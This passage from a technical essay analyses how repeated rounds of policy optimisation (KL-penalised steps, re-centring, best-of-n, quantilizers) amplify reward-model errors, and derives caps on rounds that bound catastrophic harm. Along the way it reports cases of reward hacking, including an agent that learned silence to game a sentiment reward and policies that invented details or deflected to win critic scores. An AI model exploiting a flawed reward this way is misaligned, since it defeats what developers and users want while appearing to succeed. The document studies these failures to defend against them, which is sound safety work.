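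Mixing can also do worse than the other two kinds of step. If the new policy is the greedy one, each round in the parcel example adds probability only to the refund promise and takes it from both other replies. The average true value then falls from the first round. The three kinds of step can be compared at the point where the refund promise has a probability of about a fifth:

| Training | Apology | Helpful reply | Refund promise | Average true value |
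|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two penalised rounds, h = 1 | 44% | 36% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Four rounds of best-of-4 | 0% | 77% | 23% | 0.55 |
| One round of mixing, α = 0.2 | 72% | 8% | 20% | −0.12 |

The order could change with other probabilities and scores. But these three policies would look nearly equal under a limit on how often the refund promise appears, although one is much better than the starting policy and another is worse.

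### What a fixed reference policy guarantees

If the penalty always measures distance from the starting policy, the policy in the parcel example with h = 1 settles where it was after the first penalised round, and the refund promise stays at 1.7% no matter how long training continues.

There is also a limit on how far the policy can go before it settles. The starting policy pays no penalty. As long as training has not made the penalised score worse than it was at the start, the penalty paid cannot exceed the gain in average score. Hence

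KL divergence from the starting policy ≤ h × (gain in average critic score).

In the example, the critic's average score can rise by at most 2.9, so with h = 1 the policy always stays within 2.9 nats of where it began. This limit holds for any number of gradient steps, so it doesn't depend on an iteration cap. With re-centring, the inequality applies to each round separately, and after the three rounds in the first table the policy is 4.78 nats from where it began.

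Sessa and colleagues observed this difference when they trained a model to summarise news articles. When they kept the reference policy fixed and trained toward best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16, the reward levelled off, soonest with best-of-4. When they replaced the reference every 1,000 training steps and trained toward best-of-2 or best-of-4, the reward kept rising. Both approaches reached essentially the same reward at a given KL divergence from the original model, so replacing the reference raised the reward by letting the model move further from the original.

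In a version for conversational models, Sessa and colleagues moved the reference a little at every training step by averaging its weights with those of the latest policy. They compared a 2% averaging rate with replacing the reference every 50 steps. The reward rose equally fast under both methods, but the policy trained with averaging ended much closer to the original model. Averaging leaves no separate rounds to count, so a cap would have to specify both the number of gradient steps and the averaging rate.

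A developer can also reach the later points on the path with a fixed reference policy by weakening the penalty. In theory, one run with h = 3 has the same optimum as three re-centred rounds with h = 1. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests this equivalence. In one set of runs, the reference policy stayed fixed and the penalty in iteration i was 1/i of its original strength. In another, the penalty stayed constant and each iteration re-centred the reference policy. Both sets had the same optimum at each iteration, provided that the earlier iterations had converged.

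The weakening penalty did better than a constant one, and re-centring did better than both. The paper's explanation is that a re-centred penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model proved reliable in the last iteration, whereas a weaker penalty lets it move away. In a summarisation test with a billion-parameter model, more training between resets also gave a better trade-off between KL divergence and "gold" reward, which stands in for what people want. These results suggest that re-centring is not always the more dangerous choice. For the same nominal k·h, it can produce a better policy, even though it removes the limit on where training ends.

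### Why a fixed reference can stall training

Training speed also gives developers a reason to re-centre, separate from any effect on the final policy. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that training against a fixed reference policy can take exponentially many steps, even when the starting model already produces the best response quite often.

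The proof concerns REINFORCE, a basic method that repeatedly adjusts a model along the gradient of its average reward. It uses a single decision in which the best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/6. A second response has a slightly lower reward, 1 − 3ε, and a starting probability of 1/3. Many worthless responses share the remaining probability of 1/2. The aim is to get the average reward within ε of the maximum and keep it there.

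1. Early training takes probability from the worthless responses, and the average reward rises.
2. The gradient for each response is proportional to its current probability, so the second response gains faster than the best one.
3. The second response takes nearly everything, and the probability of the best response becomes exponentially small.
4. The gradient toward the best response is then exponentially small too, and the reward stays on a plateau.

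With ε at 0.0001, the bound requires at least 57 billion steps at the largest learning rate the theorem allows. Along the way, the probability of the best response falls below one in ten billion. This happens even with exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause. Best-of-n sampling from the same starting model would find the best response after six draws on average.

A penalty toward the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse. For the final policy to get within ε of the maximum, the penalty has to be weak, with h at least log 4/(3ε), or about 4,600 here. A penalty that weak doesn't noticeably pull the policy back until the probability of the best response is almost zero.

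Re-centring allows a much stronger penalty in each round, because the policy no longer has to reach its destination in one round. If each round is exact, the average reward after k rounds is within

log C/(k·h)

of the maximum, where C is the average number of draws the starting model needs to produce a best response. The best response also becomes more likely in every round. Huang and colleagues prove nearly the same bound for inexact rounds, with 2C in place of C, if the error in each round is small enough. For most prompts, every policy along the way then produces a best response at least half as often as the starting model did. For a simplified version of PPO with resets, the number of gradient steps grows roughly as 1/ε³ instead of exponentially.

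In a simulation of a similar decision with 102 responses, training with a fixed reference policy and h = 23.6 reached an average reward of 0.99 at step 7,364. With h = 0.78 and a reset every 100 steps, it took 2,911 steps, and with a reset every ten steps it took 520.

We can also check the product rule against these numbers. In this task, a reward of 0.99 requires k·h of about 23.1, or 30 exact rounds with h = 0.78, and the run with 100-step rounds reached that reward in its 30th round. The run with ten-step rounds needed 52 rounds because ten steps were too few to complete each one. When rounds are unfinished, the nominal k·h overstates how far the policy has moved. Huang and colleagues note that training runs commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round, so the k·h calculated from a log of rounds and step sizes could be far from the policy's actual movement.

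The "best" response in these theorems is the one that scores highest under the reward that training optimises. This matters for safety because the guarantee that keeps rare good responses from disappearing also applies to rare bad ones that the critic overrates. In the parcel example, the highest-scoring response is the refund promise, which the starting policy produces once in 1,000 draws. Log 1,000 is 6.9, so exact re-centred rounds are certain to bring the critic's average score within 6.9/(k·h) of its maximum, and only a policy that always promises the refund reaches that maximum.

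A stall might keep a policy away from such a response for a long time, but it would be an accident of the starting probabilities. A developer who wants more reward can end it with a reset. The theorems on gradient steps cover only models that learn a final layer over fixed features, and they treat each response as a single choice. It is still an open question how closely large language models follow them.

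### Resets when progress stops

Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) used resets in this way in *Scaling Up RL*, a study of prolonged training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following, all with answers a program could check. They kept a small KL penalty for stability, but found that it could come to dominate the training objective and shrink the updates. When scores on held-out problems fell or levelled off, they replaced the reference policy with a recent version of the model and cleared the optimiser's memory of earlier gradients.

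Training took eight consecutive runs. Held-out scores became unstable near the end of the first run. The researchers extended it anyway, and the score on programming problems dropped sharply. They reset and continued with the same settings, and the scores rose again. The third run ended when the model began repeating its answers without stopping, so they added a penalty for unfinished replies. After another plateau, they doubled the number of sampled answers per problem and reset twice more.

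By the end, the model had gained 14.7% on average in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the logic gain came from formatting, because the original model often put its answers in the wrong tags. The researchers also changed the data, the reward and the sampling between runs, so the resets cannot account for the whole improvement. The second run is the clearest evidence that the resets helped, since its settings did not change, although the researchers reset the optimiser along with the reference policy.

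A stopping rule based on held-out scores would have ended training after the first run, but Liu and colleagues used those scores to decide when to re-centre and continue. This is reasonable when answers can be checked, because the reward is close to what the developers want. If the reward comes from a learned critic, however, falling held-out scores may be a sign of overoptimisation, and re-centring would then remove the penalty that had begun to hold the policy back.

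Re-centring can also degrade the model. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) introduced it to a method that trains language models directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, either moving the reference gradually toward the latest model or replacing it with that model after a set number of steps. When *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) applied periodic updates to image generators, the models could lose the ability to produce plausible images. The paper's hypothesis is that frequent updates speed up the drift from the original model until the reference is too damaged to provide useful restraint. Its remedy lets the reference move but limits how far it can diverge from the original model. A developer could use this design to make each round easier while keeping control over the total change.

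### Splitting a budget and adding to it

For a single decision with a KL penalty, it doesn't matter whether a developer divides a total of k·h into two rounds or two hundred. Choi and colleagues show that the number of rounds can matter with other penalties, so they study splitting a fixed total T = K·h separately from adding steps of the same size.

Their two-dimensional example, in which two re-centred steps reach an endpoint that no single step can even approach, uses a point (x, y) in a plane. The loss to minimise is ½(x² + 2y²), and the penalty is the squared distance moved, divided by 2h. From (1, 1), one step ends at

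(1/(1 + h), 1/(1 + 2h)).

Two steps with h = 1 end at (1/4, 1/9). A single step reaches x = 1/4 only when h = 3, which gives y = 1/7.

In the same example, splitting a fixed total T into more steps moves the point closer to the optimum at (0, 0). With T = 2, one step ends at (1/3, 1/5), two steps at (1/4, 1/9), and four at about (0.20, 0.06). As the steps shrink, the endpoint approaches about (0.14, 0.02). A large step stops where the penalty balances the local slope, which is shallow near the optimum. Smaller steps also use the steeper slopes along the way. Limiting T alone therefore does not fix the endpoint here, though it limits how much farther splitting can move the point.

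Choi and colleagues tested both changes on nine locomotion tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded behaviour for simulated robots. The tasks pair each of three robots with three sets of recordings. Scores measure performance in the simulator, not the critic's estimate, and run from 0 for random behaviour to about 100 for an expert.

The one-step method, TD3+BC, trains a policy to maximise a learned critic's value estimate while penalising squared distance from the recorded actions. In the multi-step version, two, three or four policies train together as a chain. The first is penalised for distance from the recorded actions, each later one for distance from the policy before it, and only the last is deployed. The researchers tried 18 values of T from 0.05 to 40, with four training runs for each combination.

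| Steps (K) | Mean score, T up to 1.5 | Mean score, T above 1.5 and up to 10 | Mean score, T above 10 and up to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.6 | 41.9 | 19.3 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 63.8 | 24.9 |
| 3 | 68.7 | 71.2 | 33.2 |
| 4 | 69.1 | 79.9 | 41.4 |

The number of steps hardly matters when the total T is small, but at larger values of T, taking more steps for the same total gives much better scores. Above T = 1.5, the one-step method had an average score below 20 in 54% of the combinations of task and T, compared with 25% for four steps. Adding a step of the same size also helped at the one small step size reported, h = 0.1, where two steps averaged 67.9 and one step averaged 62.6. The researchers chose the three ranges of T after seeing the results, so the exact boundaries mean little.

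Splitting T also makes the first step smaller, so re-centring may not be the only source of these gains. The first policy supplies actions that the critic learns from, and in the four-step chains it stayed closer to the recorded actions than the one-step policy did. The deployed policy moved further from them than the first policy did. The chain may therefore do well partly because its critic trains on actions closer to the recorded ones.

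To isolate the effect of re-centring, Choi and colleagues compared two kinds of four-step chain with the same step sizes and number of updates. In the re-centred chains, each later policy used its predecessor as the reference, while in the others, every later policy used the first policy. The re-centred chains scored 0.73 points lower on average, with a 95% interval from 10.6 lower to 8.1 higher, but the effect varied widely between tasks. Re-centring raised the score by 24.9 points on Hopper with medium-quality recordings and lowered it by 32.8 on HalfCheetah with expert recordings. In two closely examined pairs of runs on the HalfCheetah task, scores fell at the second policy under both designs. At T = 7 and T = 10, they then recovered with the fixed reference but kept falling with re-centring.

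The researchers also tried a critic trained independently of the policy, which removes the first policy's influence on the critic. More steps helped on one Hopper task when T was about 2.5. On the expert recordings for Hopper and HalfCheetah at T = 1.5, single-step policies scored well with one of the two training methods, and the longer chains collapsed.

A good value of T did not transfer reliably from one body to another. When the researchers chose T on two bodies and tested it on the third, four steps beat one by 17.1 points on Hopper and 2.8 on Walker2d, but scored 8.9 points lower on HalfCheetah.

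## When a cap limits harm

The inequality H(π_K) ≤ H(D) + L·(ε + K·δ) limits how many percentage points an outcome's probability can rise, which is the wrong unit for a catastrophe. If the starting policy causes a disaster in one conversation in a million, a rise of one percentage point makes disasters about 10,000 times as common. A bound expressed as a multiple of the starting rate works much better, and it provides the strongest argument that a cap on rounds can be principled.

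Suppose that no round can make any outcome more than M times as likely as it was before that round. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, such as the money that reply a loses, or 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else. After one round,

expected cost under π₁ = Σ π₁(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ M·π₀(a)·c(a) = M × expected cost under π₀.

The second round multiplies the cost by at most M again, and so on. After k rounds,

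expected cost under π_k ≤ Mᵏ × expected cost under π₀.

This derivation doesn't use the critic, so the bound holds even if the critic is badly wrong, changes between rounds, or gives its highest scores to the most harmful replies. The developer needs to know only the total rate of catastrophes at the start and doesn't need a list of possible ones.

### The factor for each kind of round

For best-of-n, M is n. A reply can be chosen only if it is among the n draws, and the chance that it is among them is at most n times its original probability.

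A KL-penalised step multiplies the odds of any outcome by at most e^(hR), where R is the range of the critic's scores. A probability can't rise by a larger factor than its odds, so M is at most e^(hR). In the parcel example, where R is 3, this limit is about 20 for h = 1 and 1.35 for h = 0.1. A developer can enforce the range by clipping the critic's scores, but the resulting limit may still be too large to be useful. The penalty coefficient of 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1* corresponds to h = 1,000, so the limit on M is e^1,000 even if scores span only one point.

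A developer can't fix M in advance for a full greedy step, because the step can raise an action's probability from one in a million, or from zero, to one. Mixing in a share α of a new policy has the same weakness. With α at 0.01, a single round can make a one-in-a-million outcome 10,000 times as likely. The simulated robots in Choi and colleagues' experiments have no finite M either, since each policy picks one exact movement from a continuum and the previous policy gave almost every movement probability zero. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) makes this objection to a family of methods, including those that alternate between imitation and optimisation. These methods can settle on one fixed action, and then the possible loss has no limit.

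A policy can also make a rare outcome much more likely while keeping its KL divergence small. If the policy stays within 1 nat of its starting point, an outcome with an initial probability of one in a million can still reach about 9.5%. A likelihood-ratio limit of e, which also guarantees a divergence of at most 1 nat, would keep the same outcome below three in a million.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor built an agent design around such a limit in a 2016 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. A quantilizer ranks the demonstrator's possible actions by the critic's score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to how likely the demonstrator was to choose it. Each kept action becomes 1/q times as likely, so M is 1/q. According to MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), a 0.1-quantilizer's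 expected cost is at most 10 times that of the original distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, compares the idea to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where the pick is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected it.

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the highest possible score for a given level of protection. Suppose a policy takes some action more than 1/q times as often as the demonstrator. If all the cost falls on that action, the policy's expected cost is more than 1/q times the demonstrator's. To rule this out for every possible cost, a policy must keep every likelihood ratio at or below 1/q. The quantilizer gets the highest score within that limit because it starts with the top-scoring actions and gives each one as much probability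 as the limit allows until the probability runs out.

Best-of-4 and a 0.25-quantilizer have the same M, but the average reply ranks at the 80th percentile of the original distribution under best-of-4 and at about the 87th under the quantilizer. Best-of-n is simpler to run, and a commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory forum post, recommends it as nearly as good. The commenter also describes how to build a quantilizer from a language model by sampling many replies to estimate the score that marks the top fraction, then drawing new replies until one exceeds that score.

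Repeating the procedure k times, each time from the policy that the last round produced, gives a quantilizer with fraction qᵏ. The top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth. In the parcel example, one round with q = 0.1 keeps the refund promise and all of the helpful replies, and drops every apology:

| Rounds | Apology | Helpful reply | Refund promise | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
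| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | −1 |

The first round beats every result from penalised steps or best-of-4 in this example. By the third round, the quantilizer has become a maximiser. Each round makes the refund promise exactly ten times as likely, so this example actually reaches the bound.

The practical results in Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) were mixed. Carey used human play in three simulated tasks with easily exploited proxy rewards. A car earned proxy reward for being far to the right when its real task was to finish quickly, a hopping robot earned it for leaning forward, and a pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers had higher true reward than a full optimiser in all three tasks. Compared with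 plain imitation, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee didn't strictly apply, because the quantilizers learned from a limited sample of human play and only approximated the top fraction of it.

### Choosing the number of rounds

If the starting policy causes a catastrophe with probability p₀ and the developer will tolerate at most τ, the bound requires p₀·Mᵏ ≤ τ. The largest safe number of rounds is therefore

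k = log(τ/p₀) / log M, rounded down.

With p₀ at one in a million, τ at one in a thousand and best-of-4 rounds, the formula gives 4.98, so the cap is four rounds. Four rounds multiply the rate by at most 256, to about one in 3,900. A fifth would raise the bound to 1,024 in a million, just over the tolerance. After ten rounds the factor is 1,048,576 and the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the rate.

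| Kind of round | M | Rounds allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised, h = 0.1, score range 3 | 1.35 | 23 |
| Best-of-2 | 2 | 9 |
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 4 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 | 3 |
| Penalised, h = 1, score range 3 | 20.1 | 2 |
| Mixing or full greedy step | No limit | 0 |

These numbers come with a rule for adjusting them, unlike the 400-step cap in *DeepSeek-R1*. Halving h roughly doubles the allowance, and making the tolerance ten times stricter reduces the best-of-4 allowance by one or two rounds. The penalised rows assume re-centring. With a fixed reference policy, the optimum stays within a total factor of e^(hR), regardless of the number of rounds.

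The formula also assumes that every round produces exactly its target distribution. Training a network to imitate the winners of best-of-4 only approximates that distribution, and a catastrophic reply that never appears among the training samples could become more than four times as likely without anyone noticing. A developer can avoid this by running best-of-256 on the unchanged starting policy at deployment, which is equivalent to four exact rounds but requires 256 draws for every reply.

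### How loose the bound can be

The bound is close to the truth when the critic ranks the harmful outcome at the top. In the parcel example, the bound on the refund promise's probability after four rounds of best-of-4 is 25.6%, and the actual probability is 23%. For harmful replies that the critic ranks lower, the bound can be far too high. Sessa and colleagues derive the exact best-of-n distribution, which implies that best-of-n multiplies a rare reply's probability by about n·pⁿ⁻¹, where p is the fraction of all replies that score below it. After four rounds of best-of-4, a rare reply that scores above 99% of the others is about 20 times as likely as at the start, rather than the 256 times that the bound allows, and one in the middle of the ranking almost never appears.

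A developer with a good critic may therefore be able to run many more rounds than the formula allows, but would have to justify them with evidence about the critic. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) derives limits of this kind from the critic's average error and from how well the starting policy covers good replies. Other work uses the likelihood ratio itself as a penalty. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a version of best-of-n that penalises candidates that are unlikely under the starting policy, because the ordinary version still exploits reward errors when n is large.

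### The starting rate of harm

The formula needs p₀, which is hard to measure when the event is rare. If a developer sees no catastrophe in N independent conversations, the usual 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/N. It would take three million conversations without a catastrophe to support a figure of one in a million. With 10,000, the limit is three in 10,000, and a single round of best-of-4 raises the bound above one in a thousand. *Embedded Agency* raises the same difficulty for quantilizers, because someone has to estimate the expected error of the original distribution and decide how much risk is acceptable.

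The starting cost must also be a gross figure, with no benefits subtracted. Suppose that half of the staff's replies each lose the company £100 in ways the critic doesn't measure, and the other half each gain it £100, so the average net loss is zero. A 0.5-quantilizer may keep only the losing half, and then it loses £100 per reply. The bound still holds, because the gross cost has doubled from £50 to £100 per reply, but a developer who had measured only the net effect would have expected no harm.

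Carey derives guarantees on overall performance, which includes hidden effects that the explicit reward leaves out. If hidden effects can be very bad but only moderately good, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If they can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee. This is a serious restriction for an AI system with broad responsibilities, since many ordinary decisions have large consequences, both good and bad. It matters less for a customer-service system, whose hidden benefits are probably modest.

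### Imitation errors

The rate p₀ is the imitator's, and the imitator may do things that the demonstrator never would. Suppose the staff never reveal a customer's address, but the imitator does so in one conversation in 1,000. The usual training objective for imitation penalises this by only 0.001 nats. Five rounds of best-of-4 could then raise the disclosure rate to about 64%. The training objective alone could guarantee a rate below one in a million only if the imitator came within about a millionth of a nat per conversation of a perfect score, and developers have no way to measure whether it has.

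Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL limit has the same problem. An optimised policy and the demonstrator can both be arbitrarily close to the imitator while the optimised policy's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite.

Their main theorem concerns situations that have never occurred before. It assumes an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator, with more weight on shorter programs. For any hypothesis, another makes the same predictions until some new event, such as the first message in Latin, and then switches to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. No past data can distinguish the two. The second program is longer only by the code for the switch, so its weight is small but not negligible. If the switch takes 20 extra bits, the second hypothesis has about a millionth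 of the first's weight, and an optimiser can make it likely with a one-off increase of about 14 nats in KL divergence from the imitator. After the switch, the imitator itself predicts the new behaviour, so continuing it adds almost no divergence.

More training data hardly helps. It rules out simple events as triggers, but the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

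How much this threatens a cap depends on the length of the switch. At 1,000 bits, best-of-4 would need about 500 rounds to make the new behaviour likely, which is more than any sensible cap would allow. The theorem doesn't establish how long a switch would be in a real model, so the accompanying experiment matters. Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in written conversations, with the language model Mixtral as both the imitator and the student. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. By design, the agent could not exceed a KL budget for the whole conversation, which was 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

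With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. With a budget of 10 nats, it used nearly all of it on the same strategy and had moderate success. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained model to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

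By the usual formula, 10 nats corresponds to eight rounds of best-of-4, and 20 nats to fifteen. The experiment used a crude reward and the result was rudeness rather than disaster, but it shows that a fairly small budget can be enough to produce a simple pattern unlike human behavior. Ten nats corresponds to odds of 1 in 22,000, and real teachers probably answer a student with repeated silence less often than that.

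Cohen and colleagues propose starting from a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a human for help. If the true description of the demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never takes an action more often than the demonstrator would. The Mᵏ bound would then apply to the demonstrator's own rate of harm. The probability of asking for help also falls toward zero over time. But nobody has a practical way to build this imitator, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to trust the obvious approximation, an ensemble of models, when catastrophes are possible.

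### Long episodes

A limit on how much more likely each action can become multiplies over a long episode. If a system runs best-of-4 at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 4¹⁰ (just over a million) times as likely after a single round. With the earlier rate and tolerance, the formula then allows no rounds. Even best-of-2 at each step gives a factor of 1,024, slightly more than the tolerance allows.

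Suppose the staff offer a £10 credit in 10% of their messages, independently each time, and the critic ranks messages with credits above those without. With best-of-4, the system offers a credit in 34% of messages. If the only harm is the money, the expected harm rises less than fourfold. But if ten credits in a row trigger a much larger loss, the probability of that sequence rises from one in ten billion to about one in 43,000, a factor of more than 200,000. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The per-step factor is enough to limit total harm only when harm adds up over separate decisions that don't affect later situations.

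The remedy is to apply each round to whole episodes. Best-of-4 over complete conversations has M = 4, however many messages a conversation contains. But the system must generate four full conversations before choosing one, which is possible in a simulation but not with a real customer waiting. For KL limits, Cohen and colleagues similarly recommend counting the total divergence over an episode rather than the average per token. In their experiment, longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as high a proportion of empty replies, even though the divergence per token was lower.

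The acceptable risk per conversation also depends on the length of deployment. A tolerance of one in a thousand per conversation would permit a thousand catastrophes in a million conversations. If the developer wants at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of any catastrophe over that million, the limit per conversation has to be about one in a billion. The original policy in the example already far exceeds that limit, so no cap on rounds can help.

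### Setting the limit from data

A developer can also impose a likelihood-ratio limit directly and choose it from data, instead of calculating Mᵏ from the training method. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start with a policy whose risk is within the tolerance. After each round of optimisation, they cap the new policy's probability for every action at β times the safe policy's and rescale. To choose β, they reweight past observations to estimate the risk at each possible limit and add an allowance for the worst case on the next action. They then raise β from the safest value, stopping before the estimate exceeds the tolerance. The limit is always relative to the original safe policy, so it doesn't compound over further rounds of training.

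In one test, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated molecular design task. Without the control, the share of infeasible proposals rose above 80% as training continued. The control kept that share near the tolerance the researchers had chosen. Tolerances above 60% led to slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on infeasible sequences.

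These tolerances are much looser than those for a catastrophe. The guarantee allows some excess risk if the choice of β is sensitive to single observations, and it holds on average across situations rather than in each one. It also assumes exact weights, which Prinster and colleagues had to approximate. For rare harms, the worst-case allowance is the main obstacle, because it shrinks only with more observations. To certify a limit of 256 at a tolerance of one in a thousand, a developer would need roughly 256,000 observations from the safe policy, even if none of them contained harm.

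## How critic errors grow over rounds

The limit of Mᵏ times the starting rate of harm holds even if the critic is badly wrong, but it often allows only a few rounds. A developer who wants to run more has to trust the critic's scores for the actions that training makes common. Whether extra rounds help depends on what kind of error the critic makes and whether anyone corrects it during training.

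### Noise, missing data and the wrong measure

Suppose the customer-service company trains its critic on customers' ratings of past replies. The critic scores some replies too high by chance, because the few customers who rated similar ones were in a good mood. These random errors average out over all replies, but not over the high-scoring replies that training favours. If 100 replies are equally good and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of one point, the critic overrates its top-scoring reply by about 2.5 points on average.

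More rounds amplify random errors mainly when the errors stay the same from round to round. Suppose two replies have true values that differ by 0.1, and the critic's error in that difference has a standard deviation of 0.5. After 100 re-centred rounds with h = 0.1, the true difference shifts the log odds between the replies by 1. If the critic never changes, its error typically shifts them by 5 in either direction, five times the effect of the true difference. If the company trains a new critic on new ratings in every round, the errors partly cancel and typically add up to only 0.5.

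A critic can also be wrong because its data lack the relevant actions. The staff almost never promise refunds the company doesn't owe, so the critic's estimate of how customers would rate such a promise is a guess. More recordings of the same staff barely help. Each round can move the policy further from the recorded replies, toward replies the critic has even less data about. Ratings of the latest policy's replies do help, because they cover what the policy now does.

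Finally, a critic can predict ratings perfectly and still measure the wrong thing, as when customers give high ratings to replies that promise refunds. Collecting new ratings each round doesn't correct this, because customers keep rating those replies highly. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports that reward models differ in which unverifiable signals they reward, and that policies learn to produce those signals. Policies trained against one reward model invented specific details, while policies trained against another learned to deflect. Flattery, which the reward models failed to detect but did not reward, persisted without growing. This fits the product rule for penalised steps, in which a reply becomes more likely relative to other replies only if it scores higher than they do.

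### Exploiting the same errors repeatedly

Brandfonbrener and colleagues studied what happens when a critic has to learn everything from one fixed set of recordings. For a policy π, its estimates q̂ satisfy

q̂_π(s, a) = E[R₁ + γ·q̂_π(S₁, A₁)] + e(s, a),

where A₁ is the action π takes in the next situation S₁, and e(s, a) is the critic's error for that one step. The error tends to be larger where the recordings are thinner. As a simplification, they assume that e is the same for every policy, since it comes mostly from the data. The estimate then splits into two parts:

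q̂_π(s, a) = q_π(s, a) + expected discounted total of e from (s, a) onward, following π.

The errors act as an extra reward, and policy iteration learns to collect them along with the real one. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this iterative error exploitation. It works as follows:

1. The critic overestimates an action that rarely appears in the recordings.
2. The improvement step makes the policy choose that action.
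3. The next evaluation assumes that the policy will take the action, so the overestimate raises the values of earlier situations that lead there.
4. The next improvement step steers toward the action from further away, often through situations where the data are thinner still.

The five-state corridor shows the same process if advancing from state 5 earns nothing. Suppose the recordings contain no example of that move, and the critic wrongly estimates its reward at 10. If the demonstrator always stops, training goes exactly as before, and after five rounds the policy walks the whole corridor. The critic still values state 1 at 6.56, but the state's true value under this policy has fallen from 1 to 0.

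Distribution shift would make a policy that behaves unlike the recordings hard to evaluate even with a new critic. To separate this effect from that of reusing the same data and critic, Brandfonbrener and colleagues saved policies at many points during training on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They trained new critics from scratch on separate recordings of the original behaviour, then compared the new and original critics' estimates with simulated outcomes. The new critics' squared errors tended to grow as the policies moved away from the recordings, as distribution shift predicts. But the new critics did not share the systematic overestimation of the critic that had guided training, so reusing the same data and critic had added a separate bias.

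### One round against many

Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrated the problem on a 15-by-15 grid. Every move from the top right corner earned 1. Moves from squares along the left and bottom walls earned random rewards with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1. The training data consisted of 100 episodes of 100 steps each, from a demonstrator that mixed optimal behaviour (20%) with random moves (80%). The system was given the result of each move and had to learn only the rewards.

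The policy did best after a single round. In later rounds, overestimates spread from the walls across the grid. A wall move looks beneficial 31% of the time if it appears only once in the recordings, compared with 0.6% if it appears 25 times. Every round used the same penalty for leaving the demonstrator's policy, so the later rounds differed from the first only in the critic's estimates.

Many rounds of policy improvement outperformed a single round after the researchers changed the demonstrator. They mixed in a policy that always headed down and left, toward the bad walls, instead of optimal behaviour. The recordings then covered the noisy squares much better, which reduced the critic's errors. The demonstrator also reached the good corner less often, so its values carried less information about that reward to distant squares, and one round could achieve less.

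The researchers found a similar pattern on D4RL, the collection of simulated robot tasks. They compared one round, five full rounds, and an iterative method that updates the critic and policy in small gradient steps. All three took 100,000 gradient steps on the policy and used the same kind of KL penalty toward the recorded behaviour. These are average scores over three robots:

| Recorded behaviour | One round | Five rounds | Iterative method |
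|---|---|---|---|
| Medium quality | 74.8 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| Medium and expert mixed | 102.2 | 90.4 | 94.8 |
| Random | 6.9 | 11.4 | 10.4 |

Random behaviour scores poorly, but it tries a wide range of actions, which makes later evaluations more reliable. When the researchers mixed random and medium-quality recordings of HalfCheetah, one round beat the iterative method even with a surprisingly small share of medium-quality data. They advised considering many rounds when the dataset is large and covers most situations and actions, and preferring one round when the demonstrator is already fairly good but the data covers fewer of them.

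Recordings of skilled people usually belong in the second group. Competent staff rarely try bad replies, so a critic trained on their records has little data on bad replies. A developer who trusts the demonstrator enough to rely on a cap may therefore have a critic that becomes unreliable after only a few rounds.

These experiments don't show that one round is best in general. The researchers chose penalty strengths by testing policies in the simulator, and they left out refinements that other iterative methods used, such as groups of critics and early stopping. With strong penalties, the three methods also performed about equally, because the policy stayed close to the recordings.

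A later method, *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2023), runs many rounds without re-evaluating each new policy from old data. It estimates the demonstrator's values once and uses those estimates throughout. Each update can move the policy only a limited distance from the latest accepted policy. This limit shrinks by 4% per training step for the first 200 steps, to about 1/3,500 of its initial size, so later updates hardly move the policy. Without this shrinkage, training could collapse.

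On 20 D4RL tasks, the method scored a total of 1,253, compared with 905 for the one-round method of Brandfonbrener and colleagues and 831 for imitation alone. It also beat a one-round version of itself and versions that kept re-estimating the critic from the recordings. This suggests that repeated evaluation on the same data hurt performance more than repeated improvement did.

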